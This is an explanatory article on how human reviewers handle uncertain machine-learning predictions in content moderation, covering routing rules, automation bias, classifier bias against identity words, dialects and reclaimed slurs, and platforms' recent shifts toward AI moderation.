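# How human reviewers of uncertain machine predictions go wrong in content moderation, and which creators pay for it

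## How uncertain posts reach a human reviewer

Content moderation is the work of checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and the law, and deciding what happens to each post. On large platforms, algorithms usually sort the posts, carry out some steps automatically and pass unclear or sensitive cases to human moderators (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, *Inside content moderation*). Platforms divide the work this way because no workforce could read everything. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

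Reviewers, also called human moderators, decide the unclear cases. They may be employees, contractors or, on sites such as Wikipedia, volunteers. By the time a post reaches them, software has usually produced an answer, often an uncertain one. Reviewers can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Either mistake leaves a harmful post up or makes a creator lose a post, an audience or an account over something no rule forbids. Much of the research is about whether these losses are greater for under-represented creators, those from groups that are a minority on the platform, in the data that trained the software, or among the reviewers.

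### From upload to decision

Suppose a woman uploads a post complaining about an insult that a stranger sent her, and quotes the insult. Soon afterward, a machine-learning model called a classifier scores it from 0 to 1, estimating how likely the post is to break a rule. Platforms typically run many classifiers, for nudity, scams, hate speech and so on.

The next step depends on thresholds, the scores at which the platform changes how it treats a post. Suppose they are 0.3 and 0.95 (the numbers are invented). The software removes posts that score above 0.95 without human review and leaves up posts that score below 0.3. Posts in between wait in the review queue for a human decision. The woman's post contains a slur, but the sentences around it are a complaint. The classifier gives it a score of 0.58, so it goes into the queue.

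Posts enter the queue through user reports as well as scores. In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began concentrating its own detection on illegal and high-severity material. For less severe violations, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describe a greater reliance on user reports. Software also removes some posts from the queue before a person sees them. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* notes that Meta uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to remove posts that it is sure break no rule. This frees reviewers to look at posts that are more likely to be violations.

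Meta lets people appeal its moderation decisions unless there are extreme safety concerns, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* adds that the company also restores some posts after finding the mistake itself. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal channels since the law began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or roughly 50 million. A user who loses an appeal can go to an out-of-court settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

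Those percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform got it wrong, and many people with a good case never appeal. The figures also don't separate the machine's mistakes from the reviewers'.

### What a score means, and where to spend reviewers' time

A score of 0.58 can be read as a 58% chance that a post breaks the rule only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 58% of all posts with that score break the rule.

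Calibration makes it sensible to send reviewers the posts with mid-range scores. If the software labels every post above 0.5 a violation, and its scores match the actual share of violations, then 100 posts scored 0.95 include about five wrong labels, and 100 posts scored 0.55 include about 45. A careful reviewer with time for only 100 posts can correct nine times as many errors by checking the posts scored 0.55.

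Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) turned this intuition into a routing rule and tested it in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They measured the uncertainty of a score p as p × (1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and drops to about 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.01 at 0.99. This measure mixes two kinds of uncertainty. More training data helps when a comment contains new slang or odd spellings that were absent from the training data, but not when human readers disagree about the comment.

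Their rival rule, which they describe as the widely used one, sends reviewers the highest-scored comments first. To compare the two, the team trained classifiers on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, then ran them both on Wikipedia comments and on a large collection of comments from some 50 English-language news sites. They let a simulated moderator check between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. A simple identity ties the parts together:

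accuracy with review = accuracy without review + α × RE

Here α is the share of comments that the moderator checks, and RE, the "review efficiency", is the share of the checked comments that the classifier mislabelled. If the moderator checks 10% of comments and the classifier mislabelled 40% of them, overall accuracy rises by four percentage points.

Routing by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and helped the combined system better separate toxic from harmless comments. On the Wikipedia data, changing the routing rule improved that separation more than any change to the classifier did.

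As the moderator's capacity grew, the highest-score rule caught up with the uncertainty rule on efficiency and then overtook it. This happened because the classifiers produced more false alarms than missed violations, and a long enough list of high-scoring comments includes many false alarms. The highest-score rule moved ahead at a lower capacity on the news comments, where only 2.5% were toxic, than on Wikipedia, where 9.6% were. Even then, the uncertainty rule still performed better overall.

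The choice between the two rules affects whether a person reviews a creator's harmless post, which the averages don't show. Under the uncertainty rule, a harmless post with a score of 0.98 never reaches a person, while under the highest-score rule it sits near the front of the queue. Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing by score reduces false alarms but may let more violations through, while reviewing by uncertainty treats the two mistakes more evenly. They also note that some posts, including those with reclaimed slurs or counter-speech, are likely to get confident but wrong scores, so these mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Where a platform removes nothing without a moderator's approval, they suggest sending moderators a mix of high-scoring and uncertain posts.

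*Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (Andersen and Maalej, 2022) proposes a rule for when human review should stop. Reviewers receive the texts in order from most to least uncertain, and each additional review tends to improve accuracy less than the ones before it. Review stops at the point where the gain over reviewing texts at random is largest. Across three tasks, including detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, this raised the classifiers' F1 score (a standard accuracy measure) by 5.1 to 11.2%, to as much as 98 or 99%. It required up to 73.3% less human work than random checking.

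Their results also show how poorly calibrated raw scores can be. On the toxic-comment task, the simplest network labelled about 90% of comments correctly. Its average confidence was 98.3% when it was right and 89.3% when it was wrong, or roughly 97% overall, seven points above its accuracy. Running the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averaging the results lowered its average confidence on wrong answers to 83.4%, which is still far from the middle of the range.

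Calibration can also get worse when the material changes. In experiments by Kivlichan and colleagues, moving from Wikipedia to news sites weakened the link between uncertainty and error, and a training method they had hoped would counter bias made this decline larger.

Both papers predate the current generation of language models, and their numbers are out of date. The reasoning behind routing still holds, as does the case for pairing software with people, at least for finding hate speech. Manuel Tonneau of the University of Oxford, whose work appears in Hertie School's *Human-AI collaboration could improve the protection of social media users* (2025), estimated that in September 2022 Twitter was removing only about 20% of the hate speech its rules banned. Software that flags posts, with a fairly small team checking the flags, could have dealt with more than 80%, but the software alone made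 too many mistakes to run unsupervised.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Both routing papers rely on the assumption that the human reviewer is always right. Kivlichan and colleagues call their simulated moderator an "oracle", and Andersen and Maalej fill in the correct answer whenever a text goes to a person. Real reviewers get tired and misread jokes, and they are looking at the posts that are hardest to judge.

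Once reviewers can err, every queued post ends up in one of four cells.

| | Reviewer accepts the machine's label | Reviewer overrides the machine's label |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's label is right** | The right decision stands | Overcorrection: a right label becomes a wrong decision |
| **Machine's label is wrong** | Undercorrection: a wrong label becomes the decision | The reviewer repairs the error |

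An override is any decision that differs from the machine's label. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong machine labels that reviewers accept, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right machine labels that they override. Because the two rates have different denominators, a review team can do well on one and badly on the other. Reviewers who agree with everything have no overcorrection and 100% undercorrection. Automation bias, which is too much trust in the machine's output, tends to raise undercorrection and lower overcorrection.

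In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 posts, the machine labels 400 incorrectly. Reviewers accept 120 of those wrong labels, so undercorrection is 30%. They override 90 of the 600 correct labels, so overcorrection is 15%. Review nearly halves the number of wrong decisions, from the 400 that would result from accepting every machine label to 210.

If the same team reviewed 1,000 posts on which the machine was wrong only 50 times, then at the same rates they would correct 35 errors and change about 142 right labels to wrong ones. That would leave about 157 wrong decisions, about three times as many as without review. Actual reviewers would probably override the machine less often on easy posts, so the rates would change. But the example shows why it matters so much which posts a platform sends to people.

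Writing U for undercorrection and O for overcorrection, the identity from the routing experiments becomes:

accuracy with review = accuracy without review + α × [RE × (1 − U) − (1 − RE) × O]

If the reviewer is perfect, U and O are both zero and the formula reduces to the original. At the rates above, with 10% of posts under review, the gain falls from 4 percentage points to 1.9.

Either kind of error can lead to wrongful removal, the removal of a post that broke no rule. Which one does depends on the machine's label, which the table doesn't show. The woman's post scored 0.58, so the machine's label was "breaks the rule", and a reviewer who agrees undercorrects. If the classifier had returned 0.42, the label would have been "fine", and a reviewer who removed the post anyway would have overcorrected. She loses the post in both cases, but the reviewer needed to trust the machine less in the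 first case and more in the second.

### What the reviewer sees and can do

There is little public documentation of reviewers' screens, so this paragraph describes the options rather than any one company's layout. The simplest screen shows only the post. A platform can add the machine's label, which gives the reviewer something to agree with, or the score, which indicates how far to trust that label. It can highlight the words that drove the score. For the quoted insult, this would highlight the slur but not the complaint around it. The platform can also show account details such as a name, a profile picture or past violations, which add context and also show who is speaking.

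Kivlichan and colleagues left open how best to convey uncertainty to moderators. They suspected that a simple routing rule people can understand might work better than a more sophisticated one with stronger theoretical results.

Besides leaving a post up or deleting it, reviewers can also suspend the account or restrict the post's reach, which means showing it to fewer people, sometimes without telling the creator. Restricting reach fits awkwardly into the four cells, because a reviewer who only half believes a "breaks the rule" label can partly accept it by restricting the post instead of deleting it.

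### Who reviews now

Much of this work is outsourced. Stenzel and colleagues point to Kenya and the Philippines, where people review highly distressing material under precarious conditions, using guidelines and algorithms developed largely in the Global North. The cases that software leaves to them are often the most complex and upsetting. The EFF, a digital-rights group, criticises automated moderation for misjudging context but still sees sparing human moderators as the main benefit of automation.

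The Digital Services Act has made the human share of moderation easier to see. Platforms must now report the proportion of decisions they make with full or partial automation, some indicator of accuracy, and the number of moderators they employ, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The European Commission says the reports' common format lets outsiders compare platforms.

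TikTok is relying more on automation and less on human moderators. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that the company said 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct. In the first half of 2026, 94.1% of about 104 million removals were automated, according to the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks (2026). By then TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If the earlier accuracy figure still held, well over two million of the automated removals in those six months were mistakes.

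The 6% is people's share of TikTok's removals, not of all its moderation decisions. It excludes posts that a reviewer reads and leaves up, which may be common in the uncertain middle of the range.

Meta instead publishes precision, the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025 it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Precision reflects both machine and human decisions, but it doesn't measure how many violations stay up. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the rate held steady in the following quarter, except that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

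### Meta's move from reviewers to AI in 2026

Meta has changed its position on automation. In January 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, blamed automated scanning for too many mistakes and too much censorship. By that May the company was writing that large language models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas, as WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported. In December it said it would need less human review wherever the new models could do the job.

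On March 19, 2026, Meta formally announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside vendors, which supply most contract reviewers (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one company whose moderators Meta has used. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

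Meta's companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), describes the safeguards. Meta compares a system's output with the judgments of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently beats current methods. People still make the final decisions on appeals against account disabling and on reports to the police.

By June 2026, language models at Meta were handling about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report that several outlets summarised. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took the company's target to be 90% of review tasks by the end of the year, but heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) limits that figure to certain types of content. Meta had trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions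 in appeals, so the models may repeat those reviewers' habits. In The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said the models still removed or shadowbanned harmless posts and that oversight had not kept pace with the rollout.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. This is hard to reconcile with the March promise about disabled accounts. Both could be true if a person signs off at the last stage of an appeal but few users reach that stage.

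*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been "a mess". Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and others no longer existed. The employees said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly removed posts, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta denied that the system was broken. It said its latest tests show the new systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and finding 10% more actual violations.

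The complaints and the test results are compatible. "13% fewer" means that where reviewers would get 100 decisions wrong, the systems would get 87 wrong. Meta's statement doesn't include how many decisions reviewers make for every 100 errors, or a breakdown by language or group of users. An average can improve while the results for Swahili satire or reclaimed slurs get worse, because such posts are a small part of the total. The employees gave examples and impressions but no rates, and people who see the hard cases all day will encounter many failures under any system.

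Meta's comparison also has the software and people judge posts separately. It doesn't measure how well reviewers do when a post arrives with a machine's label, or how well they will do once the software handles the easy posts and leaves them mostly hard ones.

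## Which creators' posts are sent to review

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that Perspective API, Google's classifier for toxic comments, gave "I am a person" a score of 0.08 and "I am a deaf person" a score of 0.44. Under the previous section's invented thresholds of 0.3 and 0.95, the first sentence would stay up without review and the second would go to a reviewer. Neither sentence breaks a rule, but a reviewer's mistake could get the deaf writer's post removed.

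Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so a word that appears mostly in abusive examples comes to raise the score by itself. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined sentences containing neutral words for minority groups in one research dataset, HateXplain, and found that 85% of them were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data will tend to give a high score to almost any sentence containing one of those words.

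### Identity words and reclaimed slurs

Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that mention a minority group, replaced the word for that group with one for the corresponding majority group, and compared the scores from five commercial moderation services. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every sample and with every service. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and its variants and 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Sentences usually scored lower with words for Latino people than with "white".

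These scores are for posts about a group, which its members may or may not have written. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that members often do write them, since disabled people, for example, are more likely than others to write about disability. Posts that name a celebrity are much less often written by that celebrity, so a higher score affects whoever writes about that person.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still to judge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) revisits HateCheck, a 2021 test suite that pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones containing the same word. The four models in that test judged only 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to training data containing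 plenty of friendly swearing and very few friendly slurs.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight newer systems, four built for moderation and four general language models. The 300 test posts each contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had labelled them. No system's decisions reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are well behind today's best, so current systems may do better.

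Community members don't agree among themselves either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, built the collection of 300 posts and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word (here a homophobic slur) and 0.21 for the b-word. They recruited only 21 annotators, through networks of AI researchers. Except for the b-word, Perspective API's scores generally fitted these annotators' judgments better when the annotators imagined an outsider had written the post.

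A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote such a post, or who it was written for, is poorly placed to settle a question that the people concerned disagree about.

Other slang can get as high a toxicity score as a slur. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, includes terms that are insults in mainstream English but compliments in queer communities. One of the study's two classifiers rated gay men's slang as the most toxic, and the other rated bisexual women's slang highest. A platform's choice of classifier can therefore affect which creators' posts are sent to review.

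### Dialects and languages

Dialect connects the score to the creator more directly than subject matter does, because it comes from the writer. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. Some of that gap came from the people who labelled the training data. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found a similar gap in toxic-bert, a widely used open model. On average, text in African American English scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in Standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". If a platform applies one threshold to everybody, a larger share of posts in African American English will cross it.

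In languages that are scarce in the training data, moderation software both misses hateful posts and flags harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual models, on how well they ranked hateful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the software did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

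A classifier that recognises very little in a language may give nearly every post in it a low score. Creators who write in that language then seldom lose harmless posts, so they seem well treated if the platform counts only false alarms. But abuse aimed at them reaches reviewers only if somebody reports it. Lowering the threshold would send more of that abuse to review, but without better training data it would send more harmless posts too.

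### Counter-speech that quotes abuse

Classifiers often miss the distinction philosophers draw between using a phrase and mentioning it. This was a third problem for the woman in the previous section, whose post quoted a stranger's insult. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example of a person who says they deleted a hateful comment and repeats what it said. The classifier scores that person's statement higher because it contains the same hateful words.

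In *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, Golunova (2025) argues that moderation algorithms harm women both by missing a good deal of misogyny and by restricting women's lawful replies to it. Platforms have little legal reason to correct these wrongful restrictions, since they face few consequences for removing lawful posts.

Quotation may matter less than this suggests. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) deleted the quoted text from counter-speech replies, replaced slurs with the word "person", and scored the replies again. The toxicity scores hardly changed, probably because quotation was rare in those replies and their own wording scored high. A quoted slur can still determine what happens to an individual post, as it did with the woman's.

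### Five commercial services

The word-swapping test was part of a larger audit. From March to August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API. They used four English datasets, each with equal amounts of hateful and harmless text, and compared results for eight groups. The table shows results for two of the datasets. One contains comments from news sites, where the hate is mostly explicit, and the other contains social media posts that often imply a stereotype without stating it.

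| Service | News comments: harmless flagged | News comments: hate missed | Implied hate: harmless flagged | Implied hate: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

A platform that used Google's service would fill its review queue with harmless comments. If it used Perspective API, far fewer of the news comments in its queue would be harmless, but it would leave up a fifth of the hateful news comments.

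Differences between groups are larger than the averages suggest. On a partly machine-written dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the sentences were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Disabled people were badly affected by both kinds of error. Google's service flagged nearly all the harmless sentences about them in the same dataset, while most services missed much of the hate against them.

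To find out why, two of the researchers examined a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Plain descriptions and neutral sentences containing an identity word accounted for 22% to 53% of the reasons they recorded for false alarms, depending on the service. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9%, dialect for 1% to 7% and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. On this evidence, identity words lead to more false alarms than the other causes, though the mix on a real platform may differ. The researchers also thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful, so the benchmarks' labels aren't always right.

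Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen caution on the assumption that a person checks each flag. They doubt this is safe, because moderators may trust the flags too much.

### Twitch's AutoMod

On Twitch, a live-streaming site, AutoMod scans chat messages and holds suspicious ones for the streamer or a moderator to approve. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages enter this review queue. The team opened private streams where one bot posted messages, a second recorded what appeared in the chat and a third recorded what AutoMod held. They sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets, mostly with AutoMod at its strictest setting. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team used 30 developer accounts.

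AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages, but only 6% and 7% of those in the two datasets of implied hate. The researchers then took 110 hateful messages it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs, after which AutoMod caught all of them.

They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, such as educational or encouraging ones, around 20 sensitive terms. AutoMod held 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses of such words. It held "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through a message calling for separate classes for trans students because they "gross me out".

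The 89.5% and 98.5% figures come from sentences that the researchers designed to be difficult. Across all four datasets, AutoMod flagged 16% of harmless messages, an average that also includes a dataset written to fool classifiers. Still, about 44% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Better software was available at the time. Seven open language models, given Twitch's guidelines, scored at least twice as high as AutoMod on the hate it was supposed to catch.

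Twitch's moderators therefore see a queue with many slurs and identity words and very little coded abuse. Careful review can release the harmless messages but can't catch abuse that AutoMod never held.

### When the same score means different things

Errors like these leave a classifier calibrated for one group and miscalibrated for another. Suppose that 100 posts from group A and 100 from group B all score 0.6, and the machine labels all 200 "remove". In group A, 60 of the posts break the rule, as the score implies, but in group B only 40 do. A reviewer who accepts every label wrongly removes 40 posts from group A and 60 from group B, despite treating both groups the same way. In group B, the reviewer would make fewer mistakes by rejecting every label.

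An overall calibration check can easily miss this. If 950 of 1,000 posts with that score come from group A and 50 from group B, then 590 of them, or 59%, break the rule, which is almost exactly the 60% that a score of 0.6 should mean. The platform would see the problem only if it checked each group separately, which would require knowing or guessing who belongs to which group.

Choosing posts for review by uncertainty doesn't correct inflated scores, because posts with the same score get the same place in the queue. These scores also push some harmless posts past the removal threshold, so the system removes them without sending them to review.

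### Why leaving uncertain cases to people can widen the gap

A platform might try to avoid most of these mistakes by letting the software decide only when its confidence is high, which computer scientists call selective classification. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that this raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between the worst-served group and the others.

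Their explanation uses a quantity called the margin. Confidence is zero at a score of 0.5 and grows as the score moves toward 0 or 1. The margin equals the confidence when the model is right, and minus the confidence when it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore has a large negative margin. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below a cutoff τ, its accuracy on the remaining posts is:

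accuracy = share with margin ≥ τ / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

Abstaining removes predictions with margins near zero, which are right on one side of zero and wrong on the other. Whether this helps a group depends on where its margins lie. In the invented example below, each group's margins form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and only the centre differs between groups. The cutoff is 0.5 on Jones and colleagues' scale, which sends every post scored between about 0.27 and 0.73 to review.

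| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the margins | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Accuracy if the model decides everything | 84% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of posts sent to review | 24% | 37% | 37% |
| Accuracy on the posts the model still decides | 91% | 64% | 36% |
| Overall accuracy if reviewers never err | 93% | 77% | 60% |

For group X, the model makes most of its mistakes with confidence close to zero, so abstaining removes a large part of them. Group Y has many more confident mistakes, which abstaining doesn't remove, so its accuracy rises by four points, compared with seven for group X. In group Z the model is wrong more often than right, and abstaining removes more right answers than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises as the model abstains more if it started above 50% and falls if it started below.

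Both patterns appeared in real data, mostly from outside content moderation. When a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised its accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When a model identified hair colour in photographs, it was least accurate on blond men, and its accuracy on them fell further the more it abstained.

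One of the five datasets consisted of online comments. The model was least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christianity, which it tended to miss because most comments that mention Christianity are harmless. Having the model abstain more often sometimes raised accuracy on this group slightly and sometimes lowered it. These results concern missed abuse. The mathematics is the same for wrongful removals, but whether the same thing happens with them remains to be tested.

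Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues retrained their models to do as well as possible on whichever group was doing worst, the groups' margins became much more alike, and abstaining then helped the worst groups too. The method requires group labels for the training data, which platforms often lack.

The last row of the table adds the decisions on the posts that the model passes to reviewers, which Jones and colleagues left out. If reviewers never err, the gap between groups X and Y shrinks from 24 points to 16, because reviewers check more of group Y's posts. If reviewers accept every machine label, the gap stays at 24 points.

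### Whether extra scrutiny can protect a group

Prabhakaran and colleagues consider an argument that inflated scores might even help the group concerned. If reviewers started with the highest scores, they would reach posts about that group sooner, remove real abuse of its members faster, and clear the harmless posts.

This benefit depends on reviewers seeing posts before the software removes them, and on their seeing the highest-scoring posts first. If posts are instead routed by uncertainty, an inflated score can move a post further back in the queue or out of it. Going by the two audits, the benefit is also limited to abuse that contains a slur or an identity word, since coded abuse tends to score low. It goes mainly to the people targeted by abusive posts, while a mistake harms the creator of a harmless post.

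Prabhakaran and colleagues say that reviewers have their own biases and may agree with a biased system's errors. Even a correct decision can't always undo the harm of waiting for review. A creator loses nothing when a harmless post stays up during review, but a message that AutoMod holds may appear in a live chat only after the conversation has moved on.

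## Accepting the machine's label without checking it

A woman may quote a stranger's slur in a post complaining about it, and a classifier may label the post "breaks the rule". The reviewer, who can see the slur, can either read the complaint around it or accept the label and open the next post.

Rubber-stamping means confirming a label without checking it. One common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. This bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong prediction, as a reviewer would by removing the woman's post. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine failed to detect it. For example, if a threat in coded language scores 0.35 and enters the queue labeled "fine", a reviewer who relies on that label leaves the threat up.

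Both errors are undercorrections, because the reviewer accepts a wrong label. In the error of commission, a creator loses a harmless post, and in the error of omission, the target of the threat is left unprotected.

People can rely on a machine without trusting it much. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat reliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but so does wanting to save time or reduce their workload. A reviewer with a low opinion of the classifier may still accept its labels near the end of a shift.

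### Failing to look and failing to notice

A high undercorrection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, since a reviewer can study a post carefully and still accept a wrong label. A simple model separates the two. Let c be the share of labels that a reviewer checks, d the chance that a check exposes a wrong label, and f the chance that a check leads the reviewer to reject a right one. Labels that the reviewer doesn't check stand. Then:

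undercorrection = 1 − c × d

overcorrection = c × f

Here are two invented reviewers, with f at 10% for both.

| | Slow reviewer | Fast reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels checked | 90% | 33% |
| Wrong labels noticed during a check | 33% | 90% |
| Undercorrection | 70% | 70% |
| Overcorrection | 9% | 3% |

The fast reviewer accepts two out of three labels without checking them, and more time per post would help. The slow reviewer already checks nearly every label but doesn't know the rules or the slang well enough to spot the errors.

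The model also assumes that seeing the machine's label doesn't affect the reviewer's check. If the label changes how a reviewer reads the post, d falls even though the reviewer is checking it. To measure that effect, researchers need a comparison group that judges the same material without seeing the label.

### Why agreeing is easier

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) borrows an explanation from survey research, where one person often checks the codes that another has given to people's answers. Checking is work, and people tend to make as little effort as they can. They use shortcuts, such as judging a system by its first few answers. They are readier to accept a suggestion from a source they like or think competent. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they may assume that an odd answer has a good reason.

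Reviewers are also prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible. Either label is often plausible for posts with mid-range scores, so anchoring should be a particular problem in the review queue.

The screen's design can add to the imbalance. If a reviewer can confirm a label with one click but is asked for a written reason to override it, disagreeing takes longer than agreeing.

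### An experiment with emissions tables

Beck and colleagues tested several of these explanations together on 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The task was to check greenhouse gas emissions figures, not to moderate content. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers, not an AI, wrote these suggestions so that they could decide where the errors went, and they modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with similar tables.

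They varied three things at random:

- Some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one. The others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everybody received.

Everyone then judged the same seven remaining tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one. Only these seven counted toward the results.

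Participants made fewer corrections when they had to type the correct figure. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy hardly changed. In the 2025 preprint, it was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, attitudes and speed. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report the same shift toward accepting wrong suggestions in the journal version.

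Neither accuracy figure is impressive. A participant who rejected all seven suggestions without reading them would have scored 57%, and one who accepted all seven would have scored 43%.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while more creators lose harmless posts. Suppose that every post in a queue has the label "breaks the rule", and the platform starts asking reviewers to write a reason whenever they disagree. If reviewers responded as these participants did, they would release fewer posts, both harmful and harmless. Releasing fewer harmful posts would raise accuracy and releasing fewer harmless ones would lower it, so overall accuracy might not change.

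Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more correct ones, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. The study couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference. The participants who hadn't taken the survey, more than half, performed much like those with favourable views.

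The bonus made no clear difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Seeing three wrong suggestions in a row early on didn't clearly make people more careful either. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

How often participants caught errors depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors that looked like spelling or typing mistakes, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the rules for a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

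The results for another table suggest that the 31% reflects poor understanding of the accounting rules rather than automation bias. The AI's suggested figure for that table was right, but recognising this took some knowledge of how companies account for the electricity they buy, and only 21% of participants accepted it. If they had simply been deferring to the AI, nearly all of them would have accepted it. People who didn't understand the rules got both kinds of table wrong, like the slow reviewer in the model.

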